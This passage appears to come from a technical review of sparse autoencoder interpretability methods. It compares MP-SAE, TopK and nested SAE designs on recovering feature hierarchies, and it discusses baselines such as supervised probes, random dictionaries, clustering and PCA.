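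The number of steps may also matter, because extra steps can add latents that only correct small errors. The original experiment let the MP-SAE stop once the remaining error was small, whereas *SynthSAEBench* used a fixed number of steps and Grandien and colleagues always used 64. The difference in steps can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues let the number of active latents vary and still found more absorption than with TopK.

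On trained networks, the original results covered reconstruction and the overlap between latents. Later studies agree with the reconstruction results. On CLIP, the MP-SAE left 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. The findings conflict only on whether the latents match features or form links.

The MP-SAE's empty graph on CLIP partly reflects how researchers draw links. If a dictionary has a complete vector for "mammal" that already contains the "animal" direction, matching pursuit can select it and leave nothing for the animal latent to explain. The animal latent then never fires with the mammal latent, so coverage shows no link even though the dictionary has both levels. But in the earlier comma example, matching pursuit used both the punctuation and comma latents, because the dictionary stored the comma only as a refinement of punctuation. The empty graph therefore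 suggests that the MP-SAE did not learn many such refinements on CLIP.

When Grandien and colleagues instead linked its latents by masked cosine similarity, parents were at least as strong as their children in 94% of cases where both were active, but hardly any children were more specific than their parents. On CLIP, as with the handwritten digits, how much of an input a latent explains seems to be a poor indicator of how general it is.

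### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers have compared SAEs with supervised probes on finding features, but not on recovering hierarchies. In *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE peaked at about 0.88. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify these features much more accurately than any of the SAEs did.

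On real networks, Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their benchmark tasks. Chanin cites further studies in which supervised methods outperformed SAEs at classification and steering. But a researcher has to choose the concepts before training probes. Someone who trains probes for "punctuation mark" and "comma" already knows which is the parent, so training good probes doesn't count as discovering a hierarchy.

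Random dictionaries are another useful baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one. The random SAE scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the trained SAE, and 0.69 on automatic explanation, against 0.79. An SAE can therefore get much of the trained SAE's score on these tests without learning any features. None of the comparisons of links included a random dictionary, although Grandien and colleagues compared several of their measures with the scores expected from random links or images.

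None of these studies compared SAEs with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar items. Grandien and colleagues adapted a measure from that field to test whether latents that respond to similar images have a common parent. The correlations on CLIP were low for every design: 0.25 for the sparsity-nested SAE, 0.22 for the width-nested one, 0.19 for TopK, 0.08 for the H-SAE and 0.02 for the EWG-SAE. A clustering tree would be a demanding baseline for sibling similarity, since clustering groups similar items by design, but it would still need to be tested for whether parents are more general than their children.

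Principal component analysis is missing from the comparisons too. Cao and colleagues used it only to plot their child latents in two dimensions. It would be a natural control for designs that rank latents by how much they explain, because it produces such a ranking without sparsity or any notion of parents and children. If its leading components separated broad categories as well as the early latents of a Matryoshka SAE do, the coarse-to-fine order of those latents would be weak evidence that nested training captures more than the largest differences in the data.
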